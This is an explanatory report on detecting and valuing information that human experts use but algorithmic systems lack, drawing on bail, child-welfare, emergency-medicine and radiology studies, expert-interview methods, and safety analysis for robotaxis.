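The social workers' later decisions suggest that staff were right to override many of the low scores. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But these figures cover only the families that staff chose to investigate, so, as with bail, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the other families.

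It's also unclear how much the staff relied on information that the tool could never have received. They heard the call, and the caller's account or tone of voice may have worried them. But they could also look up the family's history in the county's database, which still had the correct records. In many cases they may have been using ordinary data that the fault had kept from the tool. The study mostly measures whether staff agreed with the score the tool should have displayed, so it is better evidence that people can catch a faulty score than that they can improve on a correct one.

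De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these staff had learned to assess cases before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked with a score might be less likely to question it.

### Bail hearings by video

In June 1999, Cook County, Illinois, moved most felony bail hearings in Chicago to closed-circuit television, which reduced what judges could perceive. The most serious cases, typically homicides and sexual assaults, stayed in person. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007. After adjusting for inflation, it found that average bail rose by 51% in the cases that moved to video. Bail rose by 13% in the cases that stayed in person, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

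Given the timing and the comparison group, the new procedure probably caused most of the jump, but it is less clear which part of the procedure was responsible. Judges saw a poor black-and-white picture that made dark-skinned defendants especially hard to see. The camera was separate from the defendant's screen, so defendants looking at the judge could appear to be avoiding eye contact. The video therefore added a misleading cue as well as removing real ones.

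Defendants also lost the chance to whisper to a lawyer standing beside them. Hearings lasted about 30 seconds, and the public defender in the courtroom had never met the client. Some of the increase could therefore have come from facts that nobody told the judge, rather than from visual cues the judge missed.

Diamond and colleagues didn't test whether the decisions became less accurate. They had no data on which defendants came back to court, and the average bail amount is little evidence of accuracy. Judges who demand 51% more from everyone may predict who will return just as well as before. Seeing defendants in person might have revealed real reasons to trust them, or it might only have made judges more sympathetic. To find out which, researchers would need to compare how many defendants missed court before and after the change, at the same release rate.

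The county went back to live hearings in December 2008, during a lawsuit over the video system. That was reasonable even without evidence about accuracy, because the procedure was keeping more people in jail for reasons nobody could justify. There is little other research. A review by the UNC School of Government, *impact of remote bail proceedings on bail decisions*, found no studies of remote hearings for lesser offences, or of their effect on the type of release conditions judges set.

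### Which cues are worth having

None of these studies tested a siren, a smell of smoke or a bump under the wheels, so applying their results to such cues takes some inference. The results suggest that a cue only people receive is most likely to be worth having when it is rare, decisive, quick to verify and tied to physical danger.

Rarity matters because developers can often add a common cue to the record, or find a proxy for it, and a formula will then weigh it more consistently than a person would. A cue that comes up once in 10,000 cases may never appear in the training data. People can still respond to a rare cue, such as a siren, because they know what it means without having seen thousands of examples.

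People are also less likely to misjudge how much a cue should count when it is decisive. A student's confident manner is weak evidence about grades, so the interviewer has to decide how much it should count against years of results, and tends to give it too much weight. Nobody has to weigh a broken leg against the man's past trips to the cinema in the same way, and if an ambulance is about to cross the junction, it doesn't matter that the light is green.

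People can correct their mistakes when they can check their impressions quickly. The child-welfare staff could check a suspicious score against the database before they acted. A driver who thinks they hear a siren can slow down and look, and will usually know within seconds whether it was real. The student interviewers had no way to check their impressions during the interview, and a judge may wait months to learn whether a defendant came back. People who rarely get feedback can stay confident in a worthless cue for their entire careers.

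When there is physical danger, a missed cue does much more harm than a false alarm, so a person can be less accurate overall and still be worth listening to. Physical danger also tends to be happening now, whereas most of the evidence against human judgement in these studies comes from forecasts of what someone will do weeks or months later, which even the best formula predicts poorly. People may be better at recognising a present condition, as the emergency doctors were with infections.

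A cue can be useful without meeting all four conditions. Nurses' worry is common and often vague, but the nurses at the Mayo Clinic were good at predicting which patients would go to intensive care. For cues of this kind, the shock-therapy study suggests having the person record what they noticed and using a formula to determine how much weight it gets.

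## How can data show that people use information the system lacks?

Data can show that experts use information the system lacks if their decisions help predict outcomes among cases that look identical to the system. Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded values, a doctor reliably admits the ones who go on to bleed again. The doctor must be using something outside those values. Researchers can look for this pattern in ordinary records, even if they don't know what the doctor noticed.

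### An expert who is less accurate but knows more

Comparing accuracy can't show whether people use information the system lacks, because an expert can use such information and still predict less accurately than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues simulated their example of the expert who registers only whether X and U are positive or negative. They drew X at random between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, and added noise to both the outcome and the expert's prediction. The algorithm, which had only X, had an average squared error of 1.33. The expert's error was 2.67, and even the best rescaling of the expert's predictions reduced it only to 1.92.

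A company that compared these figures would replace the expert. But it could reduce the algorithm's error from 1.33 to about 1.21 by subtracting the part of the expert's predictions that depends on X and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction.

So the question is whether the expert's prediction, written Ŷ, is any guide to the outcome once we know X. The null hypothesis, which the data may or may not contradict, is that it isn't:

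H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". If the data contradict H₀, the expert has information that no algorithm could extract from X. Researchers therefore don't need to choose a particular algorithm for comparison.

### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues call their test of this hypothesis ExpertTest. It has five steps:

1. Find pairs of cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
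2. Calculate the expert's error on these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then recalculate the error.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000, starting from the real data each time.
5. Count how often the shuffled decisions did better than the real ones, and settle ties at random. This share is very nearly the p-value, the probability that an expert who used only X would have done this well by luck.

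If a doctor uses only the information the system has, two patients for whom that information is identical were equally likely to get either decision, so swapping their decisions should make no difference on average. If such swaps usually make the results worse, the doctor could tell the patients apart using information the system lacks.

With yes-or-no decisions, most swaps change nothing. Suppose a doctor admits Ann and sends Ben home, and the two have identical inputs. Swapping their decisions matters only if one of them turned out to need hospital care and the other didn't. If Ann needed it, the swap creates two mistakes, a needless admission and a dangerous discharge. If Ben needed it, the swap removes one of each. Because every swap that matters adds or removes both types of mistake together, the result doesn't depend on how much worse a dangerous discharge is than a needless admission.

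In the simulated example, ExpertTest detected the expert's use of U in 94% of 100 datasets, each with 1,000 cases. When the researchers included U among the inputs, so that the expert had no extra information, the test raised a false alarm in 3% of datasets.

### Doctors and patients with bleeding in the gut

The researchers then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals between 2014 and 2018. X consisted of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which include blood test results, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient had fainted. A patient counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition.

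| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

A simple threshold on the score was more accurate than the doctors. The highest threshold was the most accurate, but a hospital using it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, which few hospitals would accept.

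ExpertTest nevertheless showed that the doctors had extra information. With 1,808 pairs, which included almost every patient, 66 swaps added mistakes and only 4 removed them. The patients in 265 of these pairs didn't match exactly, so the 1,000 closest pairs, all identical on the nine inputs, give a cleaner result. Among them, 42 swaps added mistakes and 2 removed them. If the doctors had used only the nine inputs, each of those 44 swaps would have been equally likely to add or remove mistakes, and a split this favourable to the doctors would occur about once in 18 billion tries.

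That is overwhelming evidence against luck, but it doesn't mean the doctors had a lot of extra information. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, the swap made no difference, largely because the doctors admitted most patients. Swapping decisions in all 1,808 pairs would have added 124 mistakes among 3,616 patients and lowered the doctors' accuracy from 0.55 to about 0.52.

### What else could explain the result

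The extra information may already be in the hospital's computers. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score. A doctor can ask about them, but many patients' medical records will also list them. The test shows only that the doctors used something outside the nine inputs, so the remedy could be as simple as adding a data field.

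The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. An admitted patient may be more likely to get an urgent procedure simply because a specialist is nearby, and the procedure then makes the admission look correct. The researchers argue that this problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because they could see when discharged patients came back. But they could see only returns to the same hospital system, so a patient who went home, bled again and went elsewhere counted as a correct discharge. These errors make the doctors look more accurate than they were, but the errors would probably have to account for most of the 42 pairs to explain the whole result.

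Poor matches can also produce a false result. If two paired patients differ slightly in X, the doctor's decisions may follow that difference, and swapping the decisions will make them less accurate even if the doctor knows nothing beyond X. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who used only three recorded inputs and had the test pair up all 500 cases. The test gave a false positive for hidden information in every simulation.

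Close matches quickly become harder to find as the number of inputs grows. To halve the typical distance between paired cases, researchers need about 4 times as much data with two inputs, but about 512 times as much with nine. A camera image has millions of pixel values, so no two street scenes will match. Researchers can instead match cases on an algorithm's prediction rather than its inputs. The test then shows whether the expert adds information to that particular algorithm's prediction, but a better algorithm might have found that information in the same images.

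A negative result may only mean that the data contain too few relevant cases. In the invented example of a robotaxi without microphones, a siren matters at 1 crossing in 10,000, so a record of 30,000 crossings by human drivers would contain about three such cases. Even if the drivers stopped for all three sirens and at no other time, three swaps would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. With five sirens, that chance would fall to one in 32, but recording five would take about 50,000 crossings. Analysts would also need another source, such as dispatch records, to know when an ambulance was coming.

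### Adding one input at a time

Researchers can narrow down where the information comes from by changing the inputs and rerunning the test. Alur and colleagues did this with three descriptions of the same patients. The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs.

| What the pairs had to match on | Identical pairs | Swaps that added mistakes | Swaps that removed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total risk score | 1,000 | 36 | 3 |
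| The nine inputs, with measurements grouped into bands | 1,000 | 42 | 2 |
| The nine inputs, with exact measurements | 0 | 36 | 6 |

The score groups blood pressure and blood test results into bands, so the doctors might have had an advantage simply because they read the exact numbers. The last row suggests this was not the main reason. The pairs in that row were all very close, though none matched exactly.

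A hospital could also match the paired patients on whether they take blood thinners. If the split changed from 42 against 2 to, say, 14 against 10, the medication would explain most of the doctors' advantage. If the split stayed about as lopsided, the hospital could try the next field, such as earlier diagnoses. If it was still lopsided after the hospital had tried every relevant field, the doctors were probably using something nobody had recorded, such as how pale the patient looked.

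The size of the imbalance is a better guide here than the p-value. Each new input leaves fewer close matches, so a result can lose statistical significance only because the test has become weaker. The order in which the hospital adds inputs also matters when they are correlated. If older patients are more likely to take blood thinners, whichever of age and medication it adds first will appear to explain most of the imbalance that the two explain together.

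Once the test has accounted for every recorded field, it can't distinguish one unrecorded cue from another. To learn which cues the experts used, researchers have to ask them or read what they wrote.

### When the decision is meant to change the outcome

The college-advising study, *Discretion in the Loop*, combined the test with advisors' notes. It covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings at Georgia State University, excluding incomplete records. Advisors recorded which of 20 types of action they took, such as recommending a schedule. The researchers paired students whose enrollment information, such as high-school grades and test scores, was similar, then swapped the advisors' actions within each pair.

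Advice is harder to study than a prediction because it is meant to change what happens. The study calls an action "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of information outside the data, and it works better because of that choice. The study proves that data on inputs, actions and outcomes can't establish all of this, since two situations can produce identical records even though the actions were expertly targeted in only one. If students who received certain advice did better than matched students who didn't, the advice may have worked, or the advisor may have given it to students who would have done well anyway.

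Five of the 20 types of advisor action had a statistically significant link with students' grades or re-enrolment. Three predicted worse grades: asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress towards a degree. The notes suggest that advisors were responding to signs of trouble, although bad advice could also explain the link. When advisors asked students to make an appointment, 109 of the reasons they gave concerned low engagement, such as a missed meeting. One note described a student with no permanent home.

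The notes also show how advisors used what they learned in conversation. For example, one advisor scheduled a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. Students whose advisors recommended a schedule were more likely to re-enrol, but the notes suggest this was because many of them already planned to come back and had asked for a schedule for that reason.

The five types, which the researchers describe as plausibly expert, made up 67% of all the advisors' actions. That figure is probably too high because it includes every action of a given type, whether or not the advisor had a special reason for it. The researchers also matched students on what the university knew at enrolment, so a warning prompted by last term's poor grades could count as using outside information even though the university had those grades on file.

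### The lens model equation

Psychologists have an older method that doesn't require matching cases. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats a person's judgement and the actual outcome as two separate results of the same cues. Researchers fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the person's judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

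r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes | 0.63 (calculated below) |
| G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions, or how well the person weighs the cues | 0.9 |
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and their formula, or how predictable the outcome is from the cues | 0.7 |
| Rs | Correlation between the judgements and their formula, or how consistent the person is | 0.8 |
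| C | Correlation between the parts of the outcome and the judgement that the formulas leave unexplained | 0.3 |

The first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.504. In the second part, the square root of 0.51 × 0.36 is about 0.428, and multiplying by 0.3 gives about 0.129. The total is about 0.63, compared with 0.50 if C were zero.

The person in this example is still less accurate than the best linear formula, which scores 0.70. A formula that weighed the cues as the person does, but with perfect consistency, would score G × Re, or 0.63, so the person's extra information only just makes up for their inconsistency. But adding the person's judgement to the best formula as another input would raise its score to about 0.73.

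A positive C doesn't prove that the person had private information, because C can also be positive when the person uses known cues nonlinearly. Suppose a nurse knows that both a very fast and a very slow pulse are dangerous. A linear formula can treat a faster pulse only as better or only as worse, so it misses the danger at one end. C would then be positive even if the nurse used only the recorded pulse. ExpertTest avoids this problem when its matches are exact, because it compares patients who have the same pulse.

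C is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 judgement tasks, in which C averaged 0.05. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average of 0.08 from earlier research and leaves C out of its own analysis because it is so small.

These averages probably understate how much people use outside information. In many of the studies, the researchers gave people only a list of cues. When a paper didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth generally assumed it was zero. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the researchers supplied them.

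Even 0.13 adds only about 0.05 to the correlation between judgement and outcome, given the average values of Re (0.79) and Rs (0.80). This small gain fits the wider evidence on people's extra cues, although an average can hide a rare cue that is decisive.

The standard equation is also awkward for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to stop a car. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* uses a version for such decisions that replaces C with three terms, only one of which measures the link between the two unexplained parts.

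### When no two cases match

For images and other complex inputs, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replaced exact matches with groups of cases that a chosen set of models can't tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and α is a small number. Within such a group, none of the models' predictions is much of a guide to the outcome. If an expert's predictions are, the expert is contributing something the models lack. The paper proves that a simple formula based on the expert's predictions then beats every model in the set. Within the group, it reduces the average squared error by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

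The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists were no more accurate than the models overall. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight models reported a collapse, so their results could not distinguish the patients in this group who had one from those who did not. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group without a collapse, but missed between 7% and 27% of those with one.

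The radiologists saw only the same X-rays as the models, so this isn't evidence of a missing channel. They must have interpreted the images differently. The researchers also defined the correct diagnosis as the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so any mistakes that radiologists tend to share would count as skill.

In another test, people looked at photos of groups who had played an escape-room game and guessed whether each group had got out. The algorithm received only 33 features taken from each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, while the best group of human judges was right 67.3% of the time. The human guesses still helped predict the result among photos the algorithm could not tell apart. The people had more information than the algorithm, but a developer could have supplied it by giving the algorithm the whole photo.

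The meaning of such a result depends on which models the researchers include. An expert who outperforms a few simple models may know a fact they lack, or may just be applying a more complicated rule to the same data. If the models cover every rule a person could plausibly follow, the expert must know a fact they lack. But adding models makes it harder to find groups that none of them can separate.

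### How much is the information worth?

A hidden cue can be statistically detectable and still make no practical difference, or be rare and save lives. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, therefore measure how much better decisions could be if someone made the best possible use of the information. They start with a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. If D is the set of decisions someone already makes and V is a new piece of information, then

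value of V = R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the highest average payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets.

The invented robotaxi shows why payoffs matter. Suppose a needless stop carries a loss of 1 unit, and driving through while a siren is sounding carries a loss of 5,000. Without microphones, the best policy is to drive through every green light, with an average loss of 0.5 units per crossing. Hearing that always recognised the siren would improve the car's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but it would eliminate this loss, which is equivalent to avoiding a needless stop at every second junction.

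To estimate what people add to an AI system, researchers can train one model to predict outcomes from the system's decisions alone and another to predict them from both the system's and the people's decisions. They then compare the results of acting on each model's predictions. They don't need a record of what the people noticed, as long as it influenced their decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to five image models and radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using two blood tests to measure the patient's condition. The reports provided information that each model lacked, and vice versa. Because the outcome came from blood tests, agreement among radiologists can't explain the result. But the radiologists may have known the patients' histories, so their extra information needn't have come from the X-rays.

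People can also fail to use information that the system gives them. In data on people trying to recognise fake videos, an AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's prediction, their final answers contained only 30%.

In an experiment with 421 people, Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure could identify a more helpful AI system. Participants estimated house prices from six features, two of which the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI model used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two models were about equally accurate.

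The first model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0. When the display also highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. A company choosing an AI assistant could therefore do slightly better by looking beyond accuracy, although the researchers deliberately created the gap in this experiment.

The measure gives an upper limit on improvement. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which describes an earlier form of the method, notes that it measures how much an ideal decision-maker could improve. Real drivers or nurses may improve much less. The estimate also depends on the payoffs, and people may disagree about how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision.

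Even after measuring how useful the information is, researchers still have to identify it. *ComplLLM* (2026) addresses this by training language models to find and explain signals in text that existing decisions don't use. A hospital could use a similar method to search nurses' comments for cues that its risk score lacks, provided the nurses had written them down.

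## How can a team find and rank the channels before deployment?

A team can find the channels that matter by interviewing experts about difficult cases and by working backwards from each dangerous decision to the facts it depends on. Statistical tests on past decisions can show that experts have information the system lacks, but not what that information is. The team can then rank the channels by how much harm the system would cause without each one, and how much of that harm a remedy would prevent.

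Experts asked to list their cues tend to leave some out. People with years of practice often recognise a situation at once without knowing which cues they used. A driver asked what they use on the road will probably mention mirrors and signs, but may forget that they knew the surface was wet from the hiss of the tyres.

### Interviews about difficult cases

The critical decision method avoids this problem by having experts describe one incident in detail. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) explains how the method grew out of studies of fire commanders. The interviewer looks for a recent incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions. The interviewer then draws up a timeline and goes back over each point where the expert's understanding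 changed or they could have acted differently.

At these points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next, what else they would have liked to know, and where a novice might have gone wrong. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) notes that interviewers ask people what information they remember using, not why they made a decision. For example, the colour of the smoke from one burning building indicated how hot the fire was.

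The researchers collect these answers in a "critical cue inventory". One inventory, from interviews with paramedics, covered signs of a heart attack that can appear before the standard symptoms. But Klein and MacGregor found it harder to obtain cues for quick decisions than for decisions that people had time to think about. Driving involves many split-second decisions, so interviews with drivers will probably miss some cues.

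Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method to interview 19 nurses in neonatal intensive care, and reported in 1993 that the nurses relied on signs of infection that were not in the textbooks. Klein and colleagues retell one case from this research. An experienced nurse walking past an incubator noticed that the baby's skin was mottled, his belly was slightly rounded, and his heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. His temperature had fallen at each of the last four readings, and the trainee looking after him said he seemed sleepy. The nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics straight away.

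The trainee had noticed the falling temperature too, but had responded by turning up the incubator's heat. Software that read only the temperature could easily make the same mistake. Most of these signs could have had a harmless explanation, but together they pointed to a serious infection. Interviewers should therefore record which cues occurred together, because a list of single cues would make each one look less useful than it was.

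They should also record how early each cue appears. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes how nurses detect a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. Textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses became watchful after one or two early signs, such as a swelling belly. They usually called a doctor or senior nurse if two or more of these came with signs of infection, such as a change in colour. A belly that felt hard meant the baby needed help immediately. The late signs are clearer, but a system that detects only those would leave doctors less time to act.

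Memory can distort these accounts, so Klein and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses. Experts also like to tell the stories they are proudest of, which could fill an inventory with hunches that happened to be right. Militello therefore also asked nurses for cases in which they had wrongly suspected the disease or missed it. She found few differences between 14 highly experienced nurses and five with less experience. This suggests that a team needn't interview only veterans, although five people are too few to be sure.

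Even a careful interview can easily miss some cues, such as the absence of something. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired a missile in his direction. None of the other ships nearby mentioned a missile, so he correctly concluded that the report was probably wrong.

Interviewers should also ask when people distrust their instruments. One nurse was caring for a newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. A quick test put the baby's blood sugar between 45 and 90, and anything below 45 is critical. The nurse didn't believe the result and repeated the test several times before getting the laboratory to check. The true value was 25. A system with a field for blood sugar would have appeared to have the right information, but the number would have been wrong and the system would have had no way to see the baby shaking.

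### Hazard analysis and safety standards

Interviews can only uncover cues from situations someone has been in, but hazard analysis can also cover situations that haven't happened yet. In STPA, the method behind the earlier list of ways feedback gets lost, analysts draw a diagram of the controller, what it controls, its commands and the feedback it receives. They identify commands that would be dangerous in some conditions, then work out what could lead the controller to issue them.

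Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, applies this to an airliner crash in which the pilot raised the nose at low airspeed. The pilot believed the automatic throttle would add power, and the cockpit gave too little feedback to show it might not. For a robotaxi, a dangerous command would be to drive through a green light as an ambulance approaches. The software might issue that command because it has classified the junction as clear. If a building hides the ambulance from the cameras, lidar and radar, nothing would correct the error.

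Because the analysis starts from the decision, it can reveal the need for a microphone even if nobody had considered one. Thomas also lists missing information from outside the control loop as a possible cause, which could include a warning from a passer-by. But STPA is a general method that isn't built on a list of human senses, so an analyst who realises that the car needs to know about a hidden ambulance still has to think of sound. One solution is to do the analysis twice, first with a human driver as the controller and then with the AI, and compare the feedback in the two diagrams. The driver's diagram would include the siren, the bump felt through the seat and the voice of someone at the window.

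Car makers also use ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance rather than by system failures. Engineers look for functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA applied to driverless cars at emergency scenes, and for the "triggering conditions" that expose them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. For a car without microphones, the insufficiency is that it can't detect sound, and the triggering condition is a siren behind a building.

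ISO 21448 has separate sections on insufficiencies in planning algorithms and in sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out commands). Engineers can easily record there that a camera struggles in glare. They are more likely to overlook a sensor the car never had, because they have no component whose limits they can study. According to ASAM, developers must also show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe scenarios. More test driving provides little evidence of this if the car's recordings don't capture the danger.

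*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and fills the gap with other standards, including UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). UL 4600 requires a company to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that its vehicle is acceptably safe. Much of the standard consists of prompts about things the company might have forgotten. Koopman, quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, calls these "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved road.

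UL 4600 also covers what changes when no human operator is present to deal with faults. Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. A bus driver may smell burning wiring, feel a tyre going soft or hear a passenger cry out. For each of the driver's duties, a team can work out which sense the driver uses and whether the vehicle has an equivalent.

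A prompt list covers only what its writers thought to include, and the 2020 edition has extensive lists only for light road vehicles, so a hospital or shipping company would need to write its own. The standard also offers little to a team that wants to keep a human driver as a safeguard because, as ANSI notes, its scope excludes how much human drivers or supervisors reduce or add to risk.

### Taking a channel away from skilled people

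Interviews and hazard analysis can identify dozens of cues, and experts may be wrong about which ones they rely on. In a removal trial, researchers take one channel away from skilled people and measure how much worse they perform. For example, drivers in a simulator could approach the same ambulances, hidden from view, with and without sound, in random order.

The FAA used a similar design to test drone pilots and found that sound helped with engine failures but not with heading control. Trials need to include situations that depend on the channel, because drivers will do well without sound if they can always see the ambulance.

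Sometimes a change in working practice removes a channel. In keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder, the surgeon works through small incisions with a camera and long, thin instruments. Surgeons told Klein and colleagues that these instruments lack the "feel" of open surgery. If they can't identify a duct or artery, they can switch to open surgery, where they can handle the tissue and see it directly. One surgeon described allowing another five minutes to identify a duct before opening the patient.

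A researcher who counted only injuries might wrongly conclude that touch hardly matters in this operation, because the surgeons regained it whenever they needed it by switching to open surgery. The researcher should also count those switches and measure how long the operations take, since a lack of touch would increase both.

In any trial that removes a channel, people can hide the channel's value by compensating for its loss. Suppose drivers in the simulator stop for 19 of 20 hidden ambulances with sound and 18 of 20 without it, but without sound they slow from 50 to 30 km/h at every junction. A car that couldn't hear and kept driving at 50 km/h could do far worse than these drivers, so the small difference in stops could greatly understate the value of hearing.

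Researchers can check for this by recording speed, pauses and head movements as well as mistakes. They can also turn the sound off without telling the drivers, who might then take silence to mean that no siren is near. Drivers who haven't been told are a closer match for software that makes no allowance for the missing channel. When Florida banned train horns at night, drivers who didn't know about the ban may likewise have taken silence to mean that no train was near.

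Simulators can also leave out the cue that researchers want to test. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes sepsis training for doctors at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Its designers based it on 14 interviews, which revealed cues that are hard to reproduce and so are usually missing from simulations. To simulate poor circulation, they wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice before each session. If researchers had tested the value of touch on a mannequin at room temperature, they would have found no difference, because its hands and feet would not have felt cold.

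A test that is too easy has the same effect. In a separate study of tourniquet training, the mannequins didn't bleed, which removed some key cues, and the mistake participants had to find was obvious. Nearly everyone passed, with or without the training.

Small trials may miss even large effects. In the sepsis project, 18 doctors completed 54 simulations in total. The experts' odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times the novices', but the results were compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.5 to almost 14. If a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish experts from novices, it is unlikely to measure the value of a single cue reliably.

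### How much is a detector worth?

Once a team has listed the channels, it can estimate the value of each by comparing the harm a detector would prevent with the harm its false alarms would cause. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company's robotaxis make a million trips, and in 500 of them the car needs a cue that it can get only from sound. If missing the cue leads to harm in 2% of those trips, there will be 10 incidents. A detector that catches 90% of the cues would prevent nine of them.

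Suppose the detector also raises one false alarm per 1,000 trips, and the car makes a needless stop each time. These stops are usually harmless, but 1 in 1,000 leads to an incident, such as another car hitting the robotaxi from behind. Over a million trips, the 1,000 needless stops would cause one incident, so the detector would prevent a net eight incidents. Only about a third of the alarms would be real (450 out of 1,450), but the detector would still be well worth having.

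The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False alarms | Needless stops | Incidents they cause | Net incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 trips | 100 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 1 per 1,000 trips | 1,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 per 200 trips | 5,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 per 111 trips | About 9,000 | About 9 | About 0 |
| 1 per 50 trips | 20,000 | 20 | −11 |

In general, the net number of incidents prevented is

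N × (p × h × d − a × s),

where N is the number of trips, p is the share of trips in which the cue matters, h is the chance of harm without it, d is the share of cues the detector catches, a is the number of false alarms per trip, and s is the chance that a needless stop causes harm. The detector breaks even when a = p × h × d / s, which is 0.009 here, or one false alarm per 111 trips.

The company can also reduce s by choosing a gentler response, such as slowing down instead of stopping. If slowing down were ten times less likely to cause an incident, the detector would break even at about one false alarm per 11 trips, assuming that slowing down prevented just as many collisions with ambulances. If it prevented half as many, the break-even point would be about one per 22 trips.

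The team can then compare several channels. In this table, the siren has the same numbers as before. The bump sensor addresses a rarer problem that more often leads to harm, but it misses more cases and falsely flags many potholes as people.

| Cue | Trips in which it matters | Incidents without it | Prevented by the detector | Caused by false alarms | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | 500 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
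| Bump under the wheels | 20 | 10 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Smell of smoke | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The bump and the siren are equally important cues, but the siren detector is a better purchase. The company still shouldn't ignore bumps. If better software cut false alarms from one per 100 trips to one per 1,000, the bump detector would go from causing four extra incidents to preventing five.

The hardest numbers to estimate are usually p and h, because the car's recordings may not show when the cue was present. Dispatch records can help with p for sirens, and a removal trial can help with h if it accounts for compensation. A tenfold error can reverse the decision. If harm followed in 0.2% of the 500 trips instead of 2%, the detector would prevent 0.9 incidents and cause one. The team should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values.

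The company should also count only trips in which no other sensor would have given the warning in time, or it will credit two detectors with preventing the same collision. It should then weight incidents by severity. If a collision with an ambulance is ten times as bad as the typical collision caused by a needless stop, the siren detector's benefit is equivalent to preventing 90 minor incidents, and the company can tolerate ten times as many false alarms.

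### What to do about each channel

Adding a sensor makes the most sense for the top-ranked channels, provided the software will act on the signal. The team should therefore do the calculation for the sensor, the software and the car's response together.

A proxy may be cheaper than adding the missing channel. For example, a city could send robotaxis the live positions of its ambulances. This would work around corners and in heavy traffic, but not for an ambulance from a neighbouring county that doesn't share its position. Before relying on a proxy, the team should find out who or what produces it and what would make it stop tracking the cue.

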